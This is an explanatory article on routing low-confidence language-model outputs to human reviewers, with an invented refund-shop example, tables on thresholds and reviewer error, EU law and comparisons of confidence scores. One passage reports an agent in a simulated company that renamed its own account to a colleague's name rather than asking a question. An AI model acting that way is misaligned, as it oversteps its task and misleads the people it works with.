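# Escalating low-confidence model outputs to human reviewers with the model's chain of thought

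## How confidence-based escalation works

Confidence-based escalation divides decisions between an AI model and human reviewers. The model answers every case, and the system gives each answer a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Answers that score at or above a chosen threshold, called released outputs, take effect immediately. The system escalates answers below the threshold to a reviewer, who confirms or changes them before they take effect. The escalation rate is the share of all outputs that go to reviewers.

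Confidence-based escalation is a compromise between acting on every answer without review and sending every answer to a reviewer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that the first lets every error through, while the second limits the amount of work to what reviewers can handle. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and reviewers often see it beside the answer.

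### One request, from input to label

The running example is an invented online shop that uses a language model to approve or refuse refund requests. On 2 June a customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. Its order record shows that the kettle left the warehouse on 1 May but gives no delivery date.

The model receives the customer's message, the order record and the returns policy. It writes a chain of thought and then answers "approve". The answer then gets a confidence score, in this case 0.78. The score might be the model's own stated confidence, the average probability it gave to the words of its answer, or the output of a small second model trained to predict which answers are right.

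With a threshold of 0.70, the refund goes out without review, but with a threshold of 0.85, the request joins the review queue. A reviewer reads the message, the record and the model's answer, perhaps with the reasoning, and either confirms the approval or changes it to a refusal.

The score is the model's confidence in its answer, so a refusal and an approval can both score 0.97. Some systems instead score the probability that the right answer is yes, and these need two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this version, in which the system automatically rejects cases with very low scores, accepts those with very high scores, and sends the rest to people. If the only goal is to maximise the number of correct decisions, and the probabilities are accurate, the cases most worth reviewing are those nearest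 0.5. The two cut-offs are then symmetric around 0.5 and equivalent to a single threshold on confidence.

The reviewer's decision also serves as a label, a record of the right answer that the shop can use to check its scores and retrain its models. But these labels come only from low-scoring outputs. If the model starts to make confident mistakes, perhaps after a change in the returns policy, the queue may not include them. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers.

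### What the reviewer may see

Three easily confused kinds of text can accompany the model's answer. Here is how each might read for the kettle.

The chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer:

> The policy allows 30 days from delivery. The record gives dispatch on 1 May but no delivery date or shipping method. Standard shipping takes two to five days, so the order probably arrived between 3 and 6 May, 27 to 30 days before the request on 2 June. With express shipping, it could have arrived on 2 May, 31 days before the request. I'll assume standard shipping, which puts the request in time, so I'll approve it.

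A reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of the chain of thought and often the only version a model's provider shows:

> Checked the request against the 30-day window, estimated delivery in early May, and found the request in time.

A post-hoc explanation, which the model writes once the answer is fixed:

> The customer asked for a refund within 30 days of delivery and so qualifies under the returns policy.

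The decision depends on an assumption about shipping. The assumption is explicit in the chain of thought, so a reviewer could check it by looking up the shipping method. The only trace of it in the summary is the word "estimated", and the post-hoc explanation presents the guess as fact. Chains of thought will not always reveal assumptions this clearly. Later sections address the empirical question of whether reviewers make good use of them when they do.

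### A day at the shop

The shop's model decides 10,000 requests a day. Suppose the shop has checked all of one day's decisions and sorted them by score. All the figures are invented.

| Score band | Outputs | Share correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 6,000 | 99% | 60 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 92% | 160 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 600 | 60% | 240 |
| Under 0.50 | 400 | 40% | 240 |
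| All | 10,000 | 91% | 900 |

The system compares the score with the threshold after the model finishes its answer, so moving the threshold changes who sees the answer but not the answer itself. One day's record is therefore enough to work out which answers would have gone to reviewers at any given threshold.

| Threshold | Escalated | Wrong outputs in the queue | Share of queue wrong | Errors among released outputs |
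|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 480 | 48% | 420 of 9,000 |
| 0.85 | 2,000 | 680 | 34% | 220 of 8,000 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 840 | 21% | 60 of 6,000 |

Each increase in the confidence threshold requires more reviews per additional error than the last. In the first 1,000 reviews, reviewers see 480 errors, about one for every two reviews. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 adds five reviews for each additional error, and raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 12.5.

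Real systems can concentrate errors in the same way, at least under favourable conditions. Alves and Vermeersch tested a small, two-billion-parameter open model on questions almost entirely from one reading-comprehension dataset. With their best score and a threshold of 0.53, the system could release 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy. Of the answers left in the queue, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

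### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. A well-calibrated score matches observed accuracy, so about 80% of outputs scored 0.8 should be correct. The shop's score looks well calibrated because the share of correct outputs in each band falls within the band's limits. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. ROC-AUC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The shop's table gives about 0.88 if all outputs in a band count as tied.

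Calibrated scores can still be useless for escalation. If the shop's system gave every output a score of 0.91, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 91% of the outputs are correct, but any threshold would release everything or escalate everything. If the shop picked 1,000 outputs at random for review, it could expect to find 90 errors instead of 480.

Poor calibration is a much milder fault than poor ranking. Halving every score in the table would ruin calibration but keep the outputs in the same order, so a threshold of 0.425 would do exactly what 0.85 did before. Alves and Vermeersch found both faults in their experiment. When they prompted the model to state its confidence, the scores were fairly well calibrated but had a ROC-AUC of only 0.57. A small classifier that used the model's internal state had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 but was much worse calibrated. A standard rescaling then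 fixed the classifier's calibration almost completely. This kind of rescaling can't fix poor ranking because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

A model's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, can matter to an organisation as much as its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and low-confidence verdicts went to human review. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second needed 29.6%.

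### What reviewers correct and what they spoil

The tables so far count the errors that reach a reviewer, but the reviewer may not correct them all. Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, which simplifies the mathematics but will overstate the performance of any real system. Two rates describe an imperfect reviewer. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer corrects. The false-overturn rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs under review that the reviewer wrongly changes.

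Suppose the shop's reviewers have a catch rate of 80% and a false-overturn rate of 5%, and the threshold is 0.85. The queue holds 680 wrong outputs and 1,320 correct ones. Reviewers correct 544 of the wrong ones, miss 136, and wrongly overturn 66 of the correct ones. These 202 errors, plus the 220 among released outputs, make 422 for the day, down from 900. The reviewers' mistakes also make 202 of the day's 2,000 labels false.

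Chatrath and colleagues put the same accounting into one formula:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ

Here *R* is the reliability of the whole system, *c* the share of outputs released, *a* the accuracy of those outputs, and *a*ₕ the share of escalated cases that end up right. For the shop, *R* is 0.80 × 0.9725 + 0.20 × 0.899, or about 95.8%. They warn that *a*ₕ may change with the threshold, because the threshold decides which cases reviewers get. At the shop, *a*ₕ rises from 87.8% at a threshold of 0.70 to almost 92% at 0.95, even though the reviewers' skill stays the same, because the larger queue contains more outputs that were already right. This is a reason to measure *d* and *f* separately, since a single accuracy figure for reviewers mixes their skill with the difficulty of their queue.

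At these two rates, more review can also do harm. With the same reviewers, the day's errors fall from 542 at a threshold of 0.70 to 386 at 0.95, but they would rise to 635 if people reviewed all 10,000 outputs. In the top band, reviewers would correct 48 of the 60 errors but wrongly overturn 297 of the 5,940 correct outputs. The real false-overturn rate might well be lower for such easy cases, but the shop would have to measure it to know.

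### From reading cheques to learning to defer

The idea dates to 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best possible design for a machine that reads characters from business documents such as cheques (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Smudged printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's design had one channel for each character and an extra one for rejection, which let the machine decline to answer. The design could also treat some mistakes as worse than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine.

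In 1970, at IBM, Chow published another article on the subject, which *Machine Recognition of Patterns* also reprints. Rejected characters now went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". The best rule was to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading fell below a cut-off, which depended on how bad errors were relative to rejections. Chow noted that rejection also catches some characters the machine would have read correctly, and that the first rejections remove the most errors, as in the shop's second table. Chow also showed that if the machine's probabilities are exact, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different cut-offs, without finding individual errors. The shop could similarly estimate the number of errors among its released outputs by adding up one minus the score for each, but only while its score stays calibrated.

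*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejection: ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, and novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. The kettle with no delivery date is ambiguous, while a request about a type of product the shop has just begun to sell would be novel. Novel cases are harder to catch with a threshold, because a model may be wrong about them without its confidence score falling.

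*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, and described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. At a threshold of 0.85, the shop has 80% coverage and 2.75% risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to modern image classifiers, using a method that searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit a user will accept.

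In all of this work, the analysis stops when the model declines to answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) extends it to the person who decides next, and calls this approach learning to defer. Its training objective adds the model's loss on the cases the model keeps to the human's loss on the cases it passes on, whereas the older approach assigns a fixed penalty to every rejection. The paper proves that the two objectives coincide when the human's loss is the same on every case, so the reject option is the special case in which the person's strengths and weaknesses make no difference.

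Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but does poorly on melanomas without pigment. A reject option would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. In their experiments, taking the human into account improved accuracy and fairness, though the decision-makers were simulated.

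A plain confidence threshold, like the shop's, belongs to the older tradition, since the score carries no information about the reviewers. Learning to defer also requires an estimate of how well reviewers would do on each kind of case, which may change. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most such methods treat a person's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and other influences change it over time. Their method looks at how the reviewer's recent decisions turned out before it sends the next case.

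## Deciding which outputs may be released without review

Before an organisation sets a threshold, it has to decide which outputs it would release without review if the confidence score were high enough. It can't decide this from the score, which doesn't measure how much harm an error would do or whether anyone could undo it.

### Confidence and harm

Another customer asks the shop to refund an electric heater that arrived 40 days ago and has started to smoke. The model answers "refuse" with a confidence score of 0.99, because the 30-day refund window has closed. If the score is accurate, the chance of error is 1%, compared with 22% for the kettle request.

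A mistake about the kettle costs someone the price of a kettle, but a wrong refusal for the heater might leave a customer using a dangerous appliance. Suppose the heater mistake would do 1,000 times as much damage. The expected damage from releasing the heater decision is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 kettles, compared with 0.22 of a kettle for the kettle decision. The heater decision is therefore about 45 times as risky to release, even though its score is much better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and the score relates only to likelihood.

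For rare and serious cases, such as smoking heaters, it is simpler to have a person look at every one than to set a stricter threshold, say 0.999. To use that threshold, the shop would need evidence that answers with that score are wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Showing this statistically takes about 3,000 checked cases without an error, and the shop is unlikely ever to receive 3,000 requests about smoking heaters.

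Errors also differ in how easily the shop can reverse them. If it wrongly refuses a refund on a shirt, the customer can complain and the shop can pay. If the shop sends money to a fraudster, it may never get the money back. Errors are even harder to reverse when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague a question and instead renamed its own account to the colleague's name. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back. It would not reverse a payment either, and a restored agent may pay twice. They used a language model to analyse 95 failed agent runs from public research collections and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35.

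Sometimes an organisation can reduce the harm a wrong output could do instead of adding reviewers. The shop could hold every refund for a day before paying it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents in commercial use, describes an agent that writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system, so a mistake wastes an engineer's time instead of risking an outage.

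### Four routes for a request

The shop can now release the model's answer, escalate it because the score is low, refuse to decide the request automatically, or require a review whatever the score. With the threshold at 0.85, the shop might handle four kinds of request as follows.

| Request | Model's answer | Score | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworn shirt, delivered 10 days ago | Approve | 0.97 | Release |
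| Kettle with no delivery date | Approve | 0.78 | Review |
| Refund to a card other than the one that paid | None | None | Refusal |
| Smoking heater, delivered 40 days ago | Refuse | 0.99 | Compulsory review |

Only the shirt and the kettle depend on the threshold. If the shop raised it to 0.98, a reviewer would see the shirt as well. The tables in the previous section count only requests like these two.

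When the system refuses a request, it makes no decision about the refund, which is different from deciding to refuse the refund. For example, the shop never pays refunds to a different card, because fraudsters often ask for this. The system tells customers who ask for one to request a refund to the original card instead. This rule always applies, so neither a confident model nor a reviewer would change the response.

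Compulsory review needs a rule that does not depend on the confidence score. The shop might use the product category, the price and words such as "smoke", "burn" or "injured". This rule will miss some cases, such as a customer who writes only that the heater "smells funny", so the shop should make it broad. A broad rule gives reviewers more work, much of it on answers that were right.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

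For some uses, the law limits the choice between release and review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, and shop refunds are not on it. But if the shop used its model to assess customers' creditworthiness for sales on credit, that system would normally be high-risk.

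Adding reviewers would not change this. The draft guidelines classify a system by its purpose, and the duty of human oversight follows from that classification. They also treat AI components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so the shop couldn't avoid the rules by separating the model that answers from the model that scores the answers.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires companies that develop high-risk systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation".

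It is debatable whether reviewing only low-confidence outputs would satisfy Article 14. The case that it would rests partly on the article's text, which requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and sets no general rule that a person must check each output. For remote biometric identification, the article does require two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, which suggests that lawmakers would have written a general rule if they had wanted one. Gaube and colleagues likewise count as oversight not only case-by-case checking but also the work of developers who watch for a decline in accuracy across many cases and retrain the system.

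The opposing argument rests on the words "in any particular situation". A reviewer can't override an output that takes effect before anyone sees it. If the shop's credit model confidently refused an applicant, a reviewer could only reverse the refusal later, and only if someone noticed it. For a high-risk use, a threshold alone looks hard to defend. Regular sampling of released outputs, a working way to reverse them and compulsory review of the decisions that could do the most harm would make it much easier to defend.

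In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) and the difficulty of enforcing a duty about awareness of automation bias. In confidence-based escalation, a provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the deployer usually chooses the threshold, the caseload and what appears on the reviewer's screen, any of which might encourage it.

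Courts are unlikely to settle these questions soon, because in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*), a year later than before.

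### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers more than the uses on the AI Act's list. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

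Article 22 protects each person separately, at least on the most natural reading, so reviewing the low-confidence outputs doesn't exempt the rest. At a threshold of 0.85, the shop's reviewers handle 2,000 requests a day, and the other 8,000 customers get a decision that no person has considered. A refund on a shirt probably has too small an effect for Article 22 to apply. To release credit decisions without review, however, the shop would need one of the three exceptions. Under the contract or consent exception, it would also have to offer a human review to any customer who asked, however confident the model had been.

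Lawyers have found it hard to apply Article 22 to systems like this. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), call the problem "selective automation", where a process may have adequate human input in general but still decide some people's cases by machine. They also ask whether a decision's possible effects can make it significant, or only its actual effects. Suppose the shop releases every confident approval of credit and sends every refusal to a reviewer. The released decisions may be harmless enough to fall outside Article 22 if only actual effects count, but the article applies to them if possible effects count, because each could have been a refusal.

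Having a human reviewer does not always take a decision outside the scope of Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of her poor score, she asked SCHUFA to explain its calculation, and it gave her only general information. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank would be unable to explain the score.

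How far the ruling applies to escalation is disputed. On a broad reading, a reviewer who confirms almost everything draws strongly on the model's answer, so even escalated decisions count as automated in law. On a narrow reading, the ruling covers scores that one organisation passes to another, not an organisation's review of its own model's answers. The Court did not say how much reliance makes a decision automated. Guidance from European data protection authorities sets a more practical test, which requires that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and that the review be more than a token gesture.

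The shop would have some evidence that human review is more than a token gesture. The reviewers from the previous section correct 544 outputs and wrongly overturn 66, so they change 610 of the 2,000 answers in the queue, or about 30%. A much lower figure could mean either that the reviewers barely check the answers or that the model is nearly always right.

### Routing by score in breast screening

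The main field test of routing by score comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the scans that need both. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 106,000 women, half of them randomly assigned to AI-supported reading. The software scored each of these women's scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Scans the software failed to process went to two radiologists as usual, which is a sensible default for any system that routes by score.

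| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers, in the last row, are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. They were the trial's main outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval was below 1.20, the trial's limit for "no worse", so the new procedure passed, but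 the result is not good evidence that it reduces interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the trial's analyses covered deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI is encouraging evidence for giving some cases more human attention than others, but it didn't test confidence-based escalation. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the software's confidence in an answer. The two are related because cancer is rare. Even if all 338 detected cancers had scored 10, they would make up only 9% of the scans with that score, so a higher risk mostly means less certainty that a scan is clear. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test releasing outputs without review. The software also produced no chain of thought. Radiologists could see the scores, and marks on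 suspicious areas in scans that scored 8 or more, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the extra information.

The software flagged about 1.2% of scans as extra high risk. The trial's instructions were to call the women with these scans back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists called back only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' willingness to discard the software's findings with keeping false positives low.

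Sánchez describes a better example of real release without review, a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. No specialist checked its results at the point of care. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease, missing about one case in eight, and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both rates met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

### Language models in commercial use

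Companies that use language models rely heavily on people to check them, though few publish figures. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human checks and 52% used another language model as a judge (they could choose more than one method). Of the 60 who answered a separate question, 68% said their agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened.

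The 74% includes checks that people make during development, so it is not the share of agents whose live outputs go to a reviewer. The sample is also small, the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and models have become much more capable since. The interviews provide more detail about routing. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The judge scored each response, experts reviewed the low-scoring ones, and people also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One of these teams builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. Without the random sample, that team might discover confident mistakes only through a financial loss or a delay for a patient. Some teams whose agents deal with outside customers also require human approval at critical steps, much like the shop's rule for heaters.

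Lin's *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs* is a first-hand account of a similar design at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. The system reads product descriptions and photographs and extracts details such as flavour, size and the number of sheets in a pack of tissues. A second prompt then asks the model whether the extracted value is correct, and the reply must begin with "yes" or "no". The probability that the model gives to "yes" is the confidence score. Human auditors review and correct low-scoring values, while people or a language model periodically check samples of the results for new products. Lin gives no threshold, review volume or error rate after review, so outsiders can't judge how well the routing works.

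A company might also want more than one rule for its catalogue. A wrong sheet count is a nuisance, but the same kind of product data supports badges such as "Gluten-Free", and a wrong one could make someone with coeliac disease ill. Lin describes a single rule based on low confidence, so either value would skip correction if its score were high enough.

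## Choosing and testing the confidence score

The routing rules in the previous section use the threshold for most of the shop's requests, and the threshold is only as useful as the score it is applied to. The 0.78 in the kettle example could have been any of six kinds of score, which differ in what access they need, what they cost and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Six kinds of score

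| Score | What the system needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words of output |
| Agreement | Text only | Several more full answers |
| Judge | Text only | One more model call |
| Probe | The model's internal state, plus graded answers | Almost none |
| Text classifier | Text, plus graded answers | One pass through a small model |

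A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The usual token-probability score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

score = exp( (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token) )

Here *N* is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 scores 0.80. Simply multiplying the probabilities would give 0.51, and the product would shrink as answers got longer. It matters a lot which tokens go into the mean. The score had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the explanation and formatting around it.

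Stated confidence is a number the model is prompted to give along with its answer. Instacart uses a variant in which it asks the model whether its answer is correct and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. This requires access to token probabilities.

To get an agreement score, the system runs the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If eight runs out of ten approve the kettle refund, the score is 0.8. Free text is harder to score because "within a month" and "up to 30 days" may be the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by using another model to group the answers by meaning. The score is then −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. With natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean the same give 0, an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, and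 an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A high value means low confidence, so the system has to escalate high values instead of low ones. Ten runs need about ten times as much computing as one, but as Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) point out in *The Cost of Reasoning*, they can run in parallel, so customers need not wait ten times as long.

A judge is a separate call, to the same model or a different one, that reads the question and answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch also tested a "typed-decision" model, a small model built to return this probability without writing any text.

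A probe uses the model's hidden states, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. It learns from graded answers which patterns go with correct ones. Alves and Vermeersch's probe takes 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer at the end of the answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Training it took less than two minutes once they had extracted the hidden states. But most commercial models don't expose their hidden states.

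A text classifier also learns from graded answers, but it uses only the model's input and output text, so it works with any model. Alves and Vermeersch used a small language model to turn the context, question and answer into lists of numbers, then trained standard classifiers on those lists.

### Why calibration is not enough

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share of answers that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

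ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × | accuracyᵦ − mean scoreᵦ |

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. The constant score of 0.91 from the first section would put all 10,000 refund decisions into one bin with an accuracy of 91%, so its ECE would be zero even though it is useless for routing.

The Brier score can expose this fault. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, split it into three parts:

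Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × (mean scoreᵦ − accuracyᵦ)². It is a measure of error, so lower is better despite its name. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them. Resolution is Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × (accuracyᵦ − overall accuracy)², which is high when some bins are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it depends on the model's answers and not on the score. The equation is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same score, and approximate otherwise.

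Suppose the shop gives each output its band's accuracy as its score, so the five scores are 0.99, 0.92, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. Uncertainty is 0.91 × 0.09, or 0.082. The table compares these scores with the same scores halved and with a constant score of 0.91.

| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Errors found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the band | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 480 |
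| The same, halved | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.021 | 0.273 | 480 |
| 0.91 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 90 |

The halved scores have a very poor ECE, while the constant has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score. Only resolution matches what the reviewers would find. About three-quarters of the shop's resolution comes from the 1,000 lowest-scoring outputs, which are a tenth of the total.

Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so it isn't comparable between tests on which the model's accuracy differs. It also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of predictions that are always the exact opposite of the truth, which have the highest possible resolution. ROC-AUC would be 0 in that case, revealing the reversal, so it makes sense to report both measures.

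A score can also become poorly calibrated without changing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration depends on both the score and the set of cases. If a wave of fraudulent requests cut the model's accuracy to 80%, the constant score of 0.91 would be overconfident.

If the score discriminates poorly between correct and wrong answers, reviewers have to check many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, which it gives as the average in the research literature. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% with this score means withholding 52% of the correct answers, all of which an escalation system would send to reviewers. Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, the figure is about 28%.

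### Comparing the scores on the same answers

Alves and Vermeersch compared most of these scores on 10,705 answers from one model, 81% of them correct. They had trained their probe and text classifiers on about 75,000 other answers, which a program had graded against reference answers. The last three columns of the table show the share of answers that a system could release using each score while keeping those answers 90%, 95% or 97% accurate.

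| Score | ROC-AUC | ECE | Resolution | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
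| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who chose a score by ECE would pick one of the bottom three. Stated confidence has an ECE of 0.07 because its values cluster near the model's overall accuracy, much like the constant 0.91. Stated confidence had only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, and the judge's score had 13. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, and even the answers with the highest stated confidence were less than 90% accurate, so no threshold on stated confidence met any of the targets.

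The probe was underconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers. The rescaling mentioned in the first section cut its ECE to 0.006. It also cut its Brier score from 0.16, no better than a constant score would get, to 0.09, the best of all.

ROC-AUC is a better guide than ECE, but two scores with the same ROC-AUC can still perform differently. The text classifier and the token probability both have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, yet the classifier releases 50% more answers at the 95% target, while the token probability releases more at 97%. This happens because ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas performance at a strict target depends on how many errors remain among the highest-scoring answers.

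The results may not carry over to a system like the shop's. The stated confidence and the judge's scores came from the same small model that wrote the answers, so a stronger model might do much better at both. All but 164 of the questions came from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. On those 164, which test common misconceptions, the judge had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 and the probe 0.62, a difference well within the margin of error. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consultancy that funded the study.

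They also tried the scores on six question-answering datasets that the probe was not trained on. The probe still ranked answers best, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.82, but the share of answers that could be released at the 95% target fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. With each of the other scores, the share was at most 0.4%. The probe's share fell partly because the model did worse on these datasets, with 65% of its answers correct. The 20.7% is a best case, because the researchers chose a new threshold using the same answers they tested it on. With the threshold left at 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%.

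Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement because of its cost. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested it in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using five small models that answered factual and mathematical questions. On the 842 questions for which they had every score, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten answers (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the best Brier score. A probe scored between the two, although it had learned to predict whether the model's answers would disagree, not whether they were correct.

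*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reported less clear results from an even smaller test, which used 50 difficult science questions and GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the strongest correlation with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence gave lower error rates when averaged over different shares of answers released. With so few questions, these differences were well within the margin of error.

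### Stated confidence in larger models

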